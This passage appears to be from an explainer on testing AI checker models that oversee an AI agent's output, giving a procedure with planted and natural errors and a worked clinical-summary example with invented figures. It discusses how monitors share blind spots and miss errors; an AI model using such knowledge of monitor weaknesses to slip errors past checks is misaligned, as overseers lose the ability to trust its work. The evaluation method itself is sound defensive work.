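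This depends on the judge having the same error rates for every agent. Suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and the judge accepts 90% of both agents' successes. If it accepts 10% of the first agent's failures but 35% of the second's, because it shares more of the second agent's mistakes, their measured success rates are 58% and 62.5%, which reverses their ranking.

Wang and colleagues measured the judges' quality and usefulness on the same recordings, which accounts for part of the correlation between them. Successes and failures were almost equal in number, so accuracy and balanced accuracy were nearly the same. Where errors are rare, plain accuracy would be much less informative.

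### A procedure for testing an overseer

Most of the problems above can be measured before a checker goes into use. A team can test candidates as follows:

1. Write down what counts as an error and how much support a claim needs, so that a difference in standards does not look like a failure of detection.
2. Collect sound examples of the work to be checked, and confirm them with tests, sources or experts instead of another model's opinion.
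3. Plant one error at a time in copies of sound examples, covering every type of error that matters, and have a person confirm each one.
4. Add errors that the strongest generator made by itself. Find them by checking a random sample of its work against outside evidence, since a search that relied on models to notice the errors would leave out those that all models miss.
5. Use half of the examples to choose the prompt and the threshold for objecting, and the other half for the final scores. Keep each sound example and its altered copies in the same half.
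6. Run the checkers with the evidence they will have in use and no hint that an example contains an error. Count an error as caught only if the checker identifies the actual fault.
7. Report the detection rate for each type of error and the false alarm rate. For each pair of checkers, also report how many of one checker's misses the other shares.

Suppose a publisher needs a checker for an AI agent's summaries of clinical trials. Checker A is the most capable model available and comes from the same developer as the agent. Checker B is smaller and comes from a different developer. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

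| Examples in the final half | Number | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: changed number | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Planted: swapped treatment names | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Planted: overstated conclusion | 100 | 75 | 65 |
| The agent's own errors | 100 | 50 | 65 |
| Sound summaries | 400 | 20 | 40 |

Over the whole test, A has a balanced accuracy of 86% and B has 82.5%. But three quarters of the flawed examples have planted errors, and the only errors the checker will encounter in use are the agent's own. If we exclude the planted errors and keep the same sound summaries, A has a balanced accuracy of 72.5% and B has 77.5%.

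B also misses 25 of the 50 agent errors that A misses, compared with an expected 17.5 if their misses were independent. B catches the other 25, and A catches 10 that B misses. If A and B were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 summaries contain an error. In the test, at least one of the checkers flagged 48 of the 400 sound summaries. The publisher also tests A with the full trial reports, and A catches 85 of the agent's own errors with no more false alarms than before.

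| Checking method | Errors caught (of 100) | Sound summaries rejected (of 900) | Accepted summaries with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50 | 45 | 5.5% |
| B alone | 65 | 90 | 4.1% |
| Reject if A or B objects | 75 | 108 | 3.1% |
| A with the trial reports | 85 | 45 | 1.7% |

Adding B to A catches 25 more errors but also rejects another 63 sound summaries. That is worthwhile if missing an error does more harm than about two and a half false alarms. Giving A the reports works better than using A alone, B alone, or both together, provided that the publisher can get the reports for every summary.

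The number of examples limits how much the publisher can conclude about rare errors. If a checker catches all 30 examples of one type of error, its true miss rate for that type could still be nearly 10%. The results also apply only to the version of the agent that made the errors. When its developer releases a stronger version, the publisher needs a new sample of the agent's own errors but can keep the planted ones.
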